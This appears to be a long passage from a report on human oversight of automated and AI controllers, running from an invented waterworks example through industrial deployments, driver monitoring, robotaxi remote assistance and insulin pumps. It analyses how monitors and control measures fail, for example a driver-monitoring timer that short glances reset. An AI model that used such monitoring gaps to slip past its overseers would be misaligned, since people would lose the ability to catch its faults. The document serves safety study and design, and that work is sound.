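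Better detection barely helps, since even a perfect detector would add only one true alarm every hundred days. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would reduce false alarms to one a day, so about half of all alarms would be true. Adding a second test can have a similar effect. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, raising an alarm only when both tests indicate a fault leaves one false alarm a day and still catches 98 per cent of faults. At the waterworks, though, a rise in chlorine consumption could trigger both tests at once, which would reduce the gain.

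How to respond also depends on how bad a mistake would be. With about 100 false alarms for each true one, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if missing a fault is over 100 times worse than responding needlessly. Holding the chlorine dose steady for a few minutes does little harm, so software can do it on weak evidence. Diverting a 500 m³ tank to waste is expensive, so the operator should test the water first unless time is running out.

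### What the display should show

An operator responding to an alarm needs enough information to test the system's account of events. Suppose the waterworks' comparison alarm sounds at minute 2 and the software stops raising the dose. The display could show the following.

| Information | Example at minute 2 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source readings | Chlorine 0.2 mg/L, against 0.7 mg/L predicted from the dose | Reveals the conflict directly |
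| Age and quality | Received 10 seconds ago, unchanged for three readings, calibrated six days ago | Separates a recent message from a reliable value |
| Uncertainty | Residual of 0.2 or 0.7 mg/L, depending on the cause | Stops one exact figure from hiding the conflict |
| Limits | Dose held at 1.7 mg/L, cap of 2.5 mg/L, residual limit of 2 mg/L | Shows what the system can still do |
| Time left | 32 minutes if consumption keeps rising, no immediate deadline if the sensor is stuck | Tells her how long she can investigate |

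The time the supervisor has left depends on which explanation is true. If the sensor is stuck, the real residual is a safe 0.7 mg/L. If chlorine consumption is rising by 0.1 mg/L a minute, it reaches 1.7 mg/L at minute 4 and uses up all the chlorine, and the unchlorinated water leaves the tank at minute 34. The display should count down to the earlier deadline until the supervisor has ruled out the explanation behind it.

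The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale for their decisions. But a score based only on the waterworks' model could mislead. The model might give a very high score for a reading of 0.2 mg/L because its data include that value on many dirty-water days. The score also has to account for the possibility that the sensor is wrong.

Bainbridge advises that operators should not have to switch between screens for information they need for one decision, and warns that a display ideal for normal operation can hide the start of abnormal conditions. She also supports wiring the main readings directly to their own displays and using software for the detail, so that the main readings survive a computer failure. Milford Haven is a reason to also show a valve's measured position separately from the position the controller has ordered.

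### Four conditions for effective oversight

A good display doesn't help a supervisor who lacks the authority to act. In 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss what makes oversight effective. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports four conditions for effective oversight. The questions in the table apply them to the waterworks.

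| Condition | Question for the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Access to knowledge ("epistemic access") | Can the operator see the source readings and test the water? |
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | Can she disconnect the model and divert the tank, without waiting for permission? |
| Self-control | Is she alert and free enough from other work to make a decision and carry it through? |
| Fitting intentions | Will she try to prevent harm even if it means wasting water or stopping production? |

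Gaube and colleagues, who built their 2026 framework on the seminar, divide the first two conditions more finely. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if a person is able to act and the action is feasible. These distinctions help to locate a failure. If the waterworks' display omits the chlorine reading, the information is unavailable. If the reading is on a screen that nobody opens, the problem is noticing it. If the operator sees 0.2 mg/L and assumes that the water is dirty, the problem is interpretation. More training would help with misinterpretation but not with missing information.

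Supervisors with the formal power to override an automated decision may not be able to use it in practice. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. EDPS says advisers could formally override the algorithm, but heavy workloads and unclear guidance made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Intentions are harder to observe. EDPS cites a field experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from AI. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Neither job involves machinery, but a waterworks that paid its operators a bonus for wasting less water would create a similar conflict whenever they had to decide whether to divert a tank.

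The four conditions do not specify how much of each is enough. The seminar's legal group concluded that legal criteria alone cannot settle this, because any threshold for "sufficient" oversight involves a value judgment. A plant therefore has to choose its own pass mark, preferably before seeing any test results.

### Testing the supervisor and the system together

The most direct test is to inject faults into a simulation and record what operators do. The simulation should use the real displays and alarms, but it doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the plant. Bainbridge notes that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

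Suppose the waterworks runs 60 sessions with its operators. Half contain a fault, such as a stuck or drifting sensor. The other half contain something unusual but healthy, such as dirtier water that the model is handling correctly. These are invented results:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fault sessions in which the operator realised something was wrong | 27 of 30 |
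| Correct intervention | Fault sessions in which she took the right action before the deadline | 24 of 30 |
| Wrongful intervention | Healthy sessions in which she overrode a system that was working | 3 of 30 |
| Time | From the alarm to the completed action | Median 15 minutes, slowest 31 |

Detection and correct intervention must be counted separately because failures in each need different remedies. The three operators who noticed nothing may need a better alarm. The three who noticed but acted wrongly or too late may need a clearer display, more practice or fewer steps. Sessions without a response must count as failures and, as with drivers, the slowest time matters more than the median. An operator who started from the dose alarm and took 31 minutes would still keep overdosed water out of the supply, but with only four minutes to spare.

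The operators failed to intervene correctly in 6 of 30 fault sessions (20 per cent), twice the failure rate HSE gives as typical for a well-designed system. Even if they had handled all 30 faults correctly, their true failure rate could be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 sessions without a failure. Few plants could run that many, so most should be wary of claiming such a low rate for human response.

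Because faults are rare, wrongful interventions can easily outnumber correct ones, just as false alarms outnumber true ones. If the real plant had one fault and 50 days of unusual water a year, operators with these test results would intervene correctly about 0.8 times a year and wrongly about five times. That may be acceptable if their first response is to switch to fixed dosing, which usually does little harm, but not if it is to empty the tank. Langer and colleagues recommend measuring a system's performance with and without oversight. At the waterworks, this would mean running the same 60 scenarios without an operator, to find out whether operators prevent more harm than they cause.

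Tests probably make operators look better than they are, because people expect faults in a simulator. Long, uneventful sessions and unannounced faults reduce this effect, though no simulator can reproduce a year in which nothing goes wrong. Causing more failures in the live system would be a poor alternative. Bainbridge warns that operators would stop trusting the automation, and cites a study in which people with a computer aid performed worse because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

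Trainers also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can use known faults that are new to the operator and observe how she investigates. In a useful session, every sensor might agree while the hand test gives a different answer. Sessions should also vary the workload, since Bainbridge quotes an observation that people overrode a computer much more often when they were busy.

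A result applies only to the arrangement that the plant tested. Engineers should repeat the test after they update the model, replace a sensor, move an alarm limit or redesign a screen, and after staffing changes. If the waterworks asked its operator to supervise a second plant, her 15 minutes might become 25, even with the same sensors, alarms and valves. Engineers should also repeat the test at intervals even if nothing has changed, because skills fade.

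## Oversight in factories, utilities and data centres

Several companies have let learned models control industrial equipment for months or years. Their accounts describe who monitors each system, what that person can stop and how well the system performs. But most of the figures come from companies that built or bought the system.

### Where AI is used in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's systems with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process.

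| Level | Contents | Waterworks example | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Supplies the data, rarely runs a model |
| 1: local control | Controllers for single machines | The pump's controller, with its dose cap | Small models that flag odd readings |
| 2: supervision | Control-room displays, alarms, coordinating software | Dosing model, operator's display | Models that recommend or change settings |
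| 3: site operations | Maintenance, planning, stored data | History of readings and repairs | Predictive maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business | Office and company networks | Billing, purchasing | Forecasts, language-model assistants |

A model can run at one level and affect another. Google's cooling model runs in the cloud, but its output changes settings at level 2. For oversight, the level a model affects matters more than the level it runs at, because that is where harm can start. A plant can use its network to limit what a model can affect. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the industry's main security standards blocks all communication it has not explicitly allowed. If the waterworks let readings out but no commands in, a cloud model could advise the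 operator but could not control the pump.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three uses of AI in control. The AI can propose target values to operators, which resembles advised dosing at the waterworks. It can also enter the targets itself. For example, it might raise the target residual to 0.6 mg/L, but a conventional controller would still work out the dose. Finally, the AI can set the valves directly, which resembles automatic dosing.

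### Three deployments compared

In each of these three cases, a learned model changed settings without waiting for approval. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at a university and at a building with shops, homes and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a model learns which actions earn the best score, such as the lowest energy use. The third case is a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The latest account is *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

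| | Google's data centres | Two commercial sites | ENEOS chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Thousands, read every five minutes | 50 measurements, read every five minutes | Liquid level and other process readings |
| Model | Neural networks in the cloud | Neural networks, retrained daily | Reinforcement learning, trained on a simulator |
| Actuators | Cooling equipment, such as fans | Chillers and related equipment, through 12 settings | Two valves |
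| Who supervises | Data-centre operators | Building managers, who set limits with the controls supplier, Trane | Control-room operators |
| What they can stop | AI control, at any time | AI control, with a return to the old rules | AI control, with a return to the existing controls |
| Reported result | About 30% energy savings | 9% and 13% energy savings | About 40% less steam than under manual control |
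| Who reported it | Google and DeepMind staff | DeepMind, Google and Trane staff | Yokogawa and the plant's owner |

### Google's move from advice to control

Google's model for data centre cooling at first only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the saving. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. The system that followed makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need nearly two and a half hours a day.

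Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, and only one, the human override, clearly depends on a person. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits the operators have set. The data centre's own control system then checks those actions again. If the AI violates a limit, the system switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, a fallback like those used in runtime assurance. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers can also see how confident the algorithm is.

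At Google, software checks every command, while people set the boundaries and decide when to leave AI control. This division of work is sensible. Salgado-Criado (2025) argues in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation should decide what oversight has to achieve before deciding who does it. He would give the task to a machine where the machine is better than a person in speed, reliability, cost and precision, and combine the two where neither is better in every respect.

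The savings are harder to assess. Gamble and Gao report that the performance improvement grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. They deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, and acknowledge that this sacrifices some energy savings. The gap between 30 per cent and the earlier 40 per cent can't be taken as the amount sacrificed, because the two figures may cover different sites and baselines. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says the 40 per cent claim was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in another working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may have little relevance to an operator's own sites.

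The tests at the two commercial sites give better evidence, even though the developers ran them. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the learned controller was compared with a stronger baseline than most buildings would offer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these as live field experiments but notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres, which partly answers that doubt.

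### What the cooling tests revealed about supervision

Luo and colleagues found that building managers could look at the plant and say whether something was wrong much more easily than they could list every constraint in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action, so engineers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. Other limits were so tight that Trane's old rules broke them too.

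This strengthens the case for having people watch a new system even if it has many limits. It also shows why engineers should first test the old controller against the new limits. If both controllers break a limit equally often, the problem may be the limit rather than the new controller.

The historical data also contained few examples of what happened when a setting changed, because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings. Models trained on these data often predicted energy use well without using the settings at all, so the usual accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The waterworks would face the same problem if its dose had always been 1.5 mg/L. A model could predict the residual accurately from the state of the water without learning what extra chlorine does, and it would then be useless for choosing a dose.

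The engineers therefore tested whether the models responded sensibly to changes. In one test, they raised or lowered a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5 °F in the model and compared the predicted change in energy use with what they expected. A plant's staff can run such tests before handing over control, without needing to understand the model's parameters.

Maintenance can also disrupt a learned controller. The buildings' temperature sensors drifted, and the controller learned to compensate for some of their errors. When technicians recalibrated sensors, the readings jumped, and the controller could still apply its old corrections to readings that were now accurate. Daily retraining helps, but a day adds only about 300 new examples, compared with roughly 10,000 in a month. Maintenance staff should therefore tell the controller's supervisors before recalibrating its sensors, and the supervisors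 should watch it more closely for some days afterwards.

### The chemical plant at Yokkaichi

Before the AI took over, operators at the ENEOS plant adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, despite disturbances from changing weather. Conventional automation had not managed this.

The companies introduced the AI in stages. They trained it on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past and live plant data. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the valve settings they accepted. Manual approval is practical at this pace, but it would not be at the waterworks, where the dose can change every minute. Direct control began with a 35-day run in January and February 2022. The companies say every product met its specification during that run.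 Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing.

The AI worked within fixed limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Operators could also stop the AI, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

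The staff present this as early nervousness that has since passed. It also suggests that the operators had a stop control but were unsure of their authority to use it. A plant can avoid this uncertainty by telling operators before the first day that they may stop the model without asking, and that nobody will blame them if the model was right.

Stopping the AI also returns a difficult job to people. Staff say they can go back to normal operation, but at this column that used to mean adjusting the valves by hand about 35,000 times a year. Yokogawa claims that relieving operators of this work prevents errors and improves safety, which may be true on ordinary days. After four years of AI control, however, operators may lack the practice that Bainbridge considered essential for taking over. The short periods of manual control that she suggested would preserve the skill but would use some extra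 steam.

A run of 35 days without a failure is compatible with a true rate of one failure every 12 days, at 95 per cent confidence. Sakura reports more than four years without model-related problems, which is much stronger evidence of reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, it rules out more than about one every 16 months. This record is good for a column with independent safety systems, but it would not justify removing those systems. The companies' claim of 40 per cent less steam needs more caution, since neither Control Global nor Yokogawa's case study explains how they calculated it.

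### Predictive maintenance and the missing warning

In predictive maintenance, sensors record signs of wear, such as a motor's vibration or temperature, and a model estimates which machines are likely to fail. A maintenance planner usually decides what to repair and when. A bad recommendation does little direct harm because the planner can reject it.

The greater danger is a fault that the model misses. Suppose a water company has 200 pumps, ten of which are developing a fault. The model flags eight of them, along with eight healthy pumps. Even if the planner judges all 16 warnings correctly, the other two failing pumps stay in service because she has no reason to look at them. If one is the waterworks' dosing pump, it will eventually stop without warning, and the operator will have 30 minutes before unchlorinated water leaves the tank.

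Human approval cannot correct a missed fault, because there is no warning to review. Somebody has to inspect machines without warnings, and a few random inspections are not enough. If technicians inspected 20 of the 184 pumps without a warning, they would have only a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two faulty ones. The company should keep regular inspections for pumps whose failure would be dangerous, whatever the model predicts. After every breakdown, it should also check whether the model had given a warning. If it cuts inspections because the model seems reliable, it will discover missed faults only when pumps break down.

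### Language models around the controls

The controllers at Google and ENEOS learned a single task from numerical data. Language models are also entering industrial software, but in the products Food Engineering describes, they help engineers build control systems. Mitsubishi Electric Iconics is adding an assistant to its GENESIS software to create symbols for control-room screens on request. Roy Kok, who markets the software, expects assistants to build whole applications later and thinks systems may detect new equipment and configure themselves. But he also says many current demonstrations are not always practical.

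An assistant can affect safety even if it never moves a valve, because the symbols it creates include scales and alarm levels. If it set the waterworks' high-chlorine alarm at 20 mg/L instead of 2, people might not notice the error until the alarm failed to sound. Engineers should test each generated symbol with known values, including values that should trigger its alarms.

A language model with direct access to equipment would need stronger limits. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, another vendor, recommends isolating AI tools from production equipment and requiring a person to approve any change the tools propose for critical infrastructure. These limits are reasonable while operators have so little experience with such tools.

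### How far operators let AI act alone

Data-centre operators are much more willing to let AI analyse data than to let it control equipment. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked which operational decisions respondents would allow an adequately trained AI to make. They received 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
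|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the tasks listed | 6% | 9% |

These answers measure willingness rather than use. Donnellan and colleagues add that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, so opinions may partly reflect reports about consumer chatbots. Uptime analyst Jacquie Davis, quoted by Dubie in Network World, concludes that many operators are "nowhere near the point of handing over a lot of control tasks".

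The respondents' ranking underrates the danger of an AI failing to alert people, though it makes sense if the main danger is a wrong action. An AI that gives a genuine alarm a low priority can do as much harm as one that chooses a bad setting. On average, more than 90 per cent of respondents were very or mostly confident in the quality of their data, although drifting sensors like those in Luo and colleagues' tests can look normal.

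For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in other industries including telecommunications, defence, energy and banking. Nearly all described human approval of actions as the current default, and many expected a shift to monitoring. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start, with their involvement reduced gradually as confidence grew.

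He also described engineers who had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. This is one person's recollection, but it shows why a good record with one set of permissions does not justify granting a wider set.

Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, so the results cannot show how common any practice is. The study covers generative AI in software engineering, where a reviewer can often reject faulty code before anyone runs it. Some interviewees said that the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it. Google's operators had a similar complaint, and the problem could lead companies to turn to monitoring before they have evidence that it works.

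A survey by Advania, an IT services company, found similar caution about the networks that connect industrial equipment. The Finnish news site ETN reports that AI helps staff monitor these networks, identify problems and plan changes, but rarely makes decisions alone. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, knows of no Finnish industrial site where AI changes the network without human approval. This is a vendor's account, and ETN gives neither the sample size nor the method. It is also weak evidence about AI that controls valves or pumps, because it concerns only network management.

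Lindfors says customers want to know what the AI intends to do, why, and what the risks are. He would start with tasks where people can contain any damage, and loosen the limits as the system proves reliable. Before making any change, the AI should present a plan for undoing it. He suggests that monitoring software could eventually detect a harmful change and another AI could reverse it.

Requiring an undo plan makes sense for network settings, provided the plan still works if the change cuts the connection. For physical processes, an undo plan is often not enough, because restoring an earlier setting may not reverse the effect. At the waterworks, an undo plan for dosing would also have to include diverting the water in the tank.

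## Oversight in cars, homes and insulin pumps

Managers at a plant can train an operator, set the length of her shift and test her on simulated faults before relying on her, but a company that sells an automated car or insulin pump has to rely on whoever buys it. That person may never open the manual, has other things to do, and supervises the machine even when she is tired or has been drinking. She also sees little of what the sensors measure. A driver cannot look up the radar signal that her car has just ignored, whereas the waterworks operator can look up the chlorine reading and test the water.

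### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation by how they divide the work between car and driver.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, notices hazards and failures, and takes over unprompted |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and requests a takeover when it cannot continue | May look away, but must respond to the request |
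| 4 | Does all the driving in a limited area or set of conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Need not take over |

At Level 2, the driver is on the loop and can't rely on a signal when she is needed. At Level 3, a takeover request alerts her, but this helps only if the car detects in time that it is reaching its limits. Drivers then take a few seconds on average to respond, and some take far longer. At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe stop without the driver, so her response time no longer matters.

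Drivers of Level 2 cars need to know what their car will miss, but manufacturers do not always tell them. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, gives an example from the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless sudden braking disrupts surrounding traffic. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limitation. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind moving traffic for months has little reason to expect that it will not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

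### What a driver-monitoring camera can miss

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If she looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If she still doesn't look back at the road, it adds a continuous sound and an alert she can feel, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or a complete stop. In the cars that the NTSB investigated, glancing at the road for only 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer.

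On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h), and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. In the last 5 seconds, during which the car covered about 167 metres, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

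He had received two warnings in the half-minute before the crash, and investigators calculate that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The timer could not detect this pattern because it measured each glance separately. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever getting a warning, while watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

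Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds, and must also detect glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded the 10-second total, so a system that met these criteria should have detected his distraction.

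A second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, exposed a different weakness. A Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The monitoring data recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. A camera image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and investigators concluded that she was probably using her phone. When they had a test driver look at a phone in the same position, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road.

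This resembles the waterworks' stuck chlorine sensor, because any range check would accept "looking ahead" as a normal reading. The camera measures where the eyes point, which is only a rough guide to what a driver has noticed. Ford's camera system also wasn't meant to detect drowsiness or impairment, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol.

The investigators want Ford's driver monitoring to count repeated short glances away from the road and to detect when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the road. These changes are worth making, although two crashes are too few to estimate how many lives they would save. But a better camera does not make people good at monitoring automation, and some of the report's other recommendations depend less on the driver. BlueCruise worked even if the driver had turned off automatic emergency braking, and its optional speed-limit feature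 allowed settings up to 20 mph over the limit. The investigators recommend that Ford require automatic emergency braking to be on when BlueCruise is in use and reduce how far over the limit drivers can set the speed. If the Philadelphia car had been traveling at 45 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact, and a lower speed helps whether or not the driver is sober.

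### What Tesla's recall changed

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has examined a much larger number of crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes.

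For 109 frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Autopilot's checks on their engagement.

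The figures are good evidence that the checks did not keep these drivers attentive. They do not show how often Autopilot users are inattentive, because a sample of crashes leaves out drivers who looked up in time. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

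Another 111 crashes followed drivers apparently switching off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 that the regulator studied in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Such a driver could be looking at the road and still not know that she had to steer.

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 and changed the controls through a software update. By January 2026, about 98.8 per cent of the 2.03 million cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This high completion rate doesn't show whether the update worked. In 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, and listed 20 crashes. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes NHTSA's finding that the update made no difference to when warnings began in tests with the cabin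 camera obscured. One part of the remedy, switching Autopilot on with a single pull, was not the default setting. According to a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, drivers had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving.

The regulator has since also examined Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which likewise requires the driver's constant attention. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. It is examining whether the software recognises when glare or dust reduces visibility and warns the driver. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on. Investigators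 have not confirmed that it was on, but if he was right, the car's monitoring also failed to keep him awake or stop the car in time.

### Staff who answer a driverless taxi's questions

Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4, so the passenger has no supervisory role. Waymo employs remote staff, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that they do not continuously monitor the cars. The software sends them a question when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and it can use or reject their answer. Staff usually do not drive the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

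In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each staff member. If one ride in ten prompted a question, each person would answer three or four questions an hour, which is manageable. If every ride prompted several, they would have less than a minute to answer each question.

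For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Markey is a critic of the industry, but he is right that nobody can judge the staff's workload, or how far the cars depend on people, without this figure. His report also shows that companies differ on what counts as advising and what counts as driving. Tesla told his office that its staff could take control and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

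A human answer can make a cautious system less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms. The software prompted remote staff to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. A month earlier, after a series of such incidents, Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars.

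All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed it. This failure may be inherent in the arrangement, because the software requests help when it cannot settle a question, which is also when it is least able to detect a wrong answer.

Markey's report raises the possibility that a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence contributed, but neither seems likely. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which matters little to a stationary car, and its agents who hold only a foreign licence are based overseas. A better safeguard would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Mistaking another vehicle for a school bus would only make the car wait briefly, but failing to recognise a real one could kill a child. The second agent would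 need a different camera view, because two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake.

Remote staff cannot prevent a collision that develops in a second or two. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica hit a student pedestrian, the car braked by itself. The NTSB reports that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Several companies say their cars pull over if they cannot reach staff in time. This fallback suits most streets, provided the car can find a safe place to stop without advice.

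### From glucose sensor to insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high, which can become an emergency over hours or days. Too much can push it so low that the person becomes confused or unconscious. An automated insulin delivery system works in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the tissue fluid.
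2. A controller predicts the glucose level about 30 minutes ahead.
3. It calculates a dose, allowing for earlier insulin that is still active.
4. A pump delivers the dose, and the cycle repeats, typically every five minutes.

The user still has to announce meals, estimate their carbohydrates and approve a larger dose to cover them, because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it.

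Glucose in the tissue fluid lags behind glucose in the blood, typically by 5 to 10 minutes. Suppose blood glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) a minute and the lag is 10 minutes. When the sensor shows 70 mg/dL, a common threshold for a low-glucose alarm, the blood is already at 50. An alarm based on a prediction can sound earlier, but it will be wrong more often. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it cannot remove what it has already injected, which goes on acting for hours, so the user has to eat sugar to counteract it.

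Limits on insulin delivery involve the same trade-off as the waterworks' dose cap. In the insulin system that Ngabonziza and colleagues studied, a correction for high glucose could add at most 2 units to a meal dose. This reduces the harm from a falsely high reading, but if the user forgets to announce a meal that needs 6 units, a small correction will not cover it.

When the sensor signal fails, pumps generally return to a preset background rate, and the user checks her blood glucose with a finger-prick meter and decides on further doses herself. This is a sound fallback while she is awake and well. At night, the alarm has to wake her, and low glucose can leave her too confused to respond. An overdose can therefore disable two layers of protection at once, contrary to Bridges's rule for process plants, so some users have alerts sent to a relative's phone.

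Automated insulin delivery nevertheless has well-established benefits. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to automated delivery or to a conventional pump with a glucose sensor, in a six-month trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. The 112 people with automated delivery increased the time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61 to 71 per cent of the day, while the other 56 stayed at 59 per cent. The adjusted difference between the groups was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

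Because the participants ran the system in their daily lives, the trial tested the automation together with the people supervising it. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but the trial was too small to rule out rare failures. It covered about 56 person-years of automated delivery, so the true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as one in every 19 person-years, at 95 per cent confidence.

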